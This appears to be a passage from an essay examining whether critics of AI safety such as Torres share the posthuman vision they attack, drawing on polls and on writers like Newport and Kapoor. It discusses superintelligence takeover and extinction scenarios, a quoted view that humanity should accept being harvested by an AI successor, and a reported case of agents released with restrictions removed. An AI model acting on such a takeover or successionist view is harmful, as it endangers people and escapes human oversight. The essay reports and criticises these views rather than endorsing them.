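Critics of AI safety also warn about a posthuman future, and some sound gloomier than Alexander did about ems. In May 2026 Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". If Alexander shares the enthusiasts' vision just because he argues against a version of it, Torres seems to share it too.

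### Turning the charge around

The argument can be set out in three lines:

1. Anyone who warns against a posthuman future shares the vision of that future, however much they hate it.
2. Torres warns against a posthuman future.
3. Therefore, Torres shares the vision of that future.

Torres does warn against such a future. Torres also calls the promised utopia a "mirage", but this casts doubt on the paradise, not on the elimination of our species. Anyone who finds it absurd to conclude that Torres shares the vision must either give up the idea that a warning is enough or explain what "shares the vision" means. If it means only taking posthumans seriously enough to argue about them, the conclusion is true and harmless, and the same claim about Alexander is just as harmless. If it means wanting posthumans, the conclusion is false, and critics need more than Alexander's warnings to show that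 he wants them.

Not every critic relies on the first line. Torres's test for a TESCREAList requires a belief that we ought to create posthumans, so Torres can consistently not count as one. The argument works only against the broader rejoinder that people who condemn a digital future are still caught up in it.

Torres's past helps explain why the rejoinder is tempting. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres recalls being an active member of the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019, and cites a 2023 survey that ranked Torres sixth among the most prolific contributors to the literature on existential risk. In the essay *Rational Capitulationism* (2009), Torres criticized some transhumanists for "implausibly utopian visions" but defended the movement's core project of re-engineering people and the world after weighing the risks and benefits of each technology.

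In 2009, Torres attacked one version of the posthuman future and hoped for another, which is what critics now suspect many AI safety advocates of doing. Torres still attacks utopian visions but now opposes the whole project. The main change was in what Torres wanted, so a reader who saw only the attacks could not tell whether Torres wrote them before or after it.

### What the builders believe

The critics' best answer is that they are warning about some very rich people who believe in a posthuman future and are trying to build it, and that the public should know what these people want even if they will never get it. Torres (2025) makes this case in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, beginning with the investor Peter Thiel. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel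 then said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

A more recent example is Elon Musk, who wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), Torres says that Musk now seems to agree with Michael Druggan, a former employee of his company xAI. Druggan had written that if a superintelligent successor harvested the atoms in our bodies to build data centres, we should "accept that fate". But Musk fired Druggan over that post, and had earlier ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page over a similar view. That one sentence from Musk is weak evidence that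 he has changed his mind, but it is a good reason to ask him whether he has.

A person can report such beliefs without sharing them, just as a historian can write about alchemists without expecting anyone to make gold. But Torres also predicts what will happen if the builders succeed. In November 2026, Torres predicted that our biological species "will almost certainly die out" if the companies build an ASI that shares the TESCREAL movement's goals. That is a claim about what the technology can do as well as what its builders want, so Torres is not only reporting their beliefs.

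Opponents of em worlds can use this answer only in part. Hanson was an economist who had written a book, and nobody with billions of dollars was trying to build the economy he described. Alexander also thought competition would push employers into drugging their ems even if no one had ever wished for such a world, so exposing anyone's ideology would not help much.

People who warn about ASI are in a much better position to give Torres's answer. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) begin *The Problem*, the MIRI text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, with the leading AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can. Like Torres, they warn about what powerful people are attempting, but they think the danger lies in the machine, while Torres thinks it lies at least as much in the plan.

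### A future that people can refuse

Torres also presents the posthuman future as something people can reject. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres recalls that the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on whole fields of emerging technology in 2000, and Torres calls a ban "the most obvious option". After the midterm elections of November 2026, Torres wrote in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) that young progressives entering Congress might listen to arguments against the ideologies behind the AI race. Torres is founding an institute to make those arguments, which suggests that Torres does not consider the posthuman future inevitable.

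Torres mostly keeps the "if" that Nordmann accused others of dropping. The November warning about extinction applies if the companies build an aligned ASI. The remark to Religion News Service has no "if", but it describes the outcome of a race, which governments can call off.

Rationalists can say all of this too. Bensinger and colleagues predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, but argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Bostrom and Alexander each proposed a speculative way to keep competition from taking over.

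The disagreement is over how long refusal should last. According to Torres, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia. By that definition, a moratorium like Joy's would itself be a catastrophe if it lasted forever, even if everyone lived comfortably under it.

Alexander takes a similar view of AI. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres quotes an open letter in which Alexander told the psychologist Steven Pinker that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He would rather give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment. He can therefore tell people to refuse Hanson's ems for good without wanting them to do the same with superintelligence.

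Torres takes the letter to mean that an aligned ASI should turn willing people into "digital super-beings". The passage Torres quotes does not mention uploading. Another reader Torres quotes thought Alexander was advocating a utopia in which AIs hold the power. The letter is strong evidence that Alexander thinks advanced AI is central to humanity's future, but much weaker evidence that he thinks digital people are central to it.

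### No successors of any kind

Torres could also answer that critics want no posthumans at all. Some journalists now write about "AI successionism", the view that we should hand the world over to AI as our rightful heir. Torres objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term hides a larger group, who may reject AI heirs but want to become posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks our biological species would disappear under either plan.

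This separates Torres from most of the writers who condemned em worlds. Bostrom and Alexander had transhumanist hopes, as Yudkowsky does, so none of them could honestly give this answer. An effective altruist who worries about AI and rejects transhumanism could give it, and so could Caplan for the most part, since he thought nothing could make up for human extinction.

But the answer concerns what Torres wants, so it doesn't address the objection that Torres treats digital posthumanity as likely or gives it too much attention. The critics draw attention to it much as the people they criticize do. Torres tells journalists that Amodei expects ASI to make uploading possible within 3 to 8 years, and a reader could easily conclude that uploading is close. Critics of a technology who repeat its promoters' forecasts in this way risk what Vinsel calls criti-hype.

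Torres and Alexander also write about the moral standing of software minds, though they fear opposite mistakes. Alexander imagined employers mistreating ems who could suffer. In December 2026 Torres warned that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would give them an "ethical" excuse to put human needs second. A person can want to prevent either mistake without wanting a future full of software minds.

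### What the public fears

Torres writes that about 8.3 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want ASI or any other digital posthumans to take over, but cites no survey. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about extinction, has suggested that people will come to share his vision of the future. Torres finds this highly dubious, as did the comedian Jon Stewart when Coxon suggested it to him in an interview.

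The evidence about what people fear is better, at least in the United States. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults in September were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

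Being concerned about AI is different from expecting digital people. The pollsters asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and people can worry about an unlikely disaster, as they do when they insure a house. The AI also need not be conscious, so if it killed everyone, it might leave behind a world with no minds.

When Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Even if everyone in that 33 percent was also concerned about survival, at least 40 percent of adults were concerned about survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater worry. None of these questions mentions uploads or conscious machines.

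Eighty-six percent of respondents also supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When asked about the pace of AI, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Wanting slower AI is therefore no sign that a person has absorbed the transhumanists' picture of the future. If fearing that AI might end humanity were enough to share that picture, nearly three-quarters of Americans would share it, and the charge would not distinguish AI safety advocates from most other Americans.

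### Writers who decline the horizon

Some writers think AI matters a great deal but do not focus on superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as if it were a separate species. They instead compare it with electricity and the internet, technologies that changed the world.

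Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place people on a chart according to how seriously each person takes two things, AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing jobs and institutions from change. Few take both seriously, and STABL wants to develop that position.

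The three researchers add that some of the industry's strongest critics share the executives' outlook, because those critics see slowing the progress of AI's abilities as the main way to keep society safe. The researchers don't name these critics, but the description fits Yudkowsky and Soares well and Torres less well, since much of Torres's complaint is about the builders' goals for AI.

Kapoor and colleagues use an example from medicine to show how a different horizon leads to different questions. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that AI may speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point and ask whether drug testing could become faster, for example by simulating part of it on a computer. Someone who expects an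 all-powerful machine, or who is content to leave the trials as they are, is unlikely to ask this.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, rejects the idea of superintelligence outright but still wants to restrain the companies pursuing it. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build such a machine, and that believing they must win a race to build it makes them careless. His example is a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. By his account, OpenAI was so eager for a good score on a hacking test that it removed restrictions from AI agents and released them into a poorly secured environment. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest without crashing.

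Newport in effect keeps the strongest part of Torres's case, about powerful believers, without predicting that they will succeed. As a modest remedy, he wants the labs to concentrate on useful products and follow ordinary safety procedures. He points out that slowing the labs down would not stop work on other kinds of AI, such as systems that drive cars or study proteins.

The weakest part of Newport's essay is his confidence that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away". He does not list the innovations, and AI has been improving quickly. One reader replied that the best models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it completely by September. If Newport is wrong, his advice about careless experiments would still be good, but far too mild.

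The writers' proposals follow from what they think could happen:

| Writer | Main question | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger and colleagues | How can governments keep companies from building an ASI that kills everyone? | An aggressive policy response to prevent it |
| Torres | Who wants ASI, and what do they want it for? | Expose and oppose the ideology behind the race |
| Newport | What damage do companies do while chasing superintelligence? | Make the companies behave responsibly |
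| Kapoor and colleagues | What stands between AI's abilities and their effects on society? | Reform institutions and make society more resilient |

People with different horizons can still support similar policies. In a note on Substack, Narayanan argued that fully automated self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no people involved, is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. He does not think this is close, but he wants people to stay involved enough to control the process. The narrower ban that Casar wants from the next Congress has a similar target, although he also helped introduce the bill against superintelligence.

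Rejecting a horizon is also a judgement about the future, and it can be wrong. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes a "superintelligence perspective", which predicts that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams points out that each prediction combines a direction with a claim about speed and scale, so a sceptic can accept the direction and still doubt the speed. But he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the perspective as the work of charlatans, because many well-informed people take it seriously.

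Kapoor and colleagues have a way to test whether they are underestimating the speed. In a project called CRUX, they gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, that would be evidence for the first of the predictions Williams describes, but not evidence about whether anyone will or should upload a mind.
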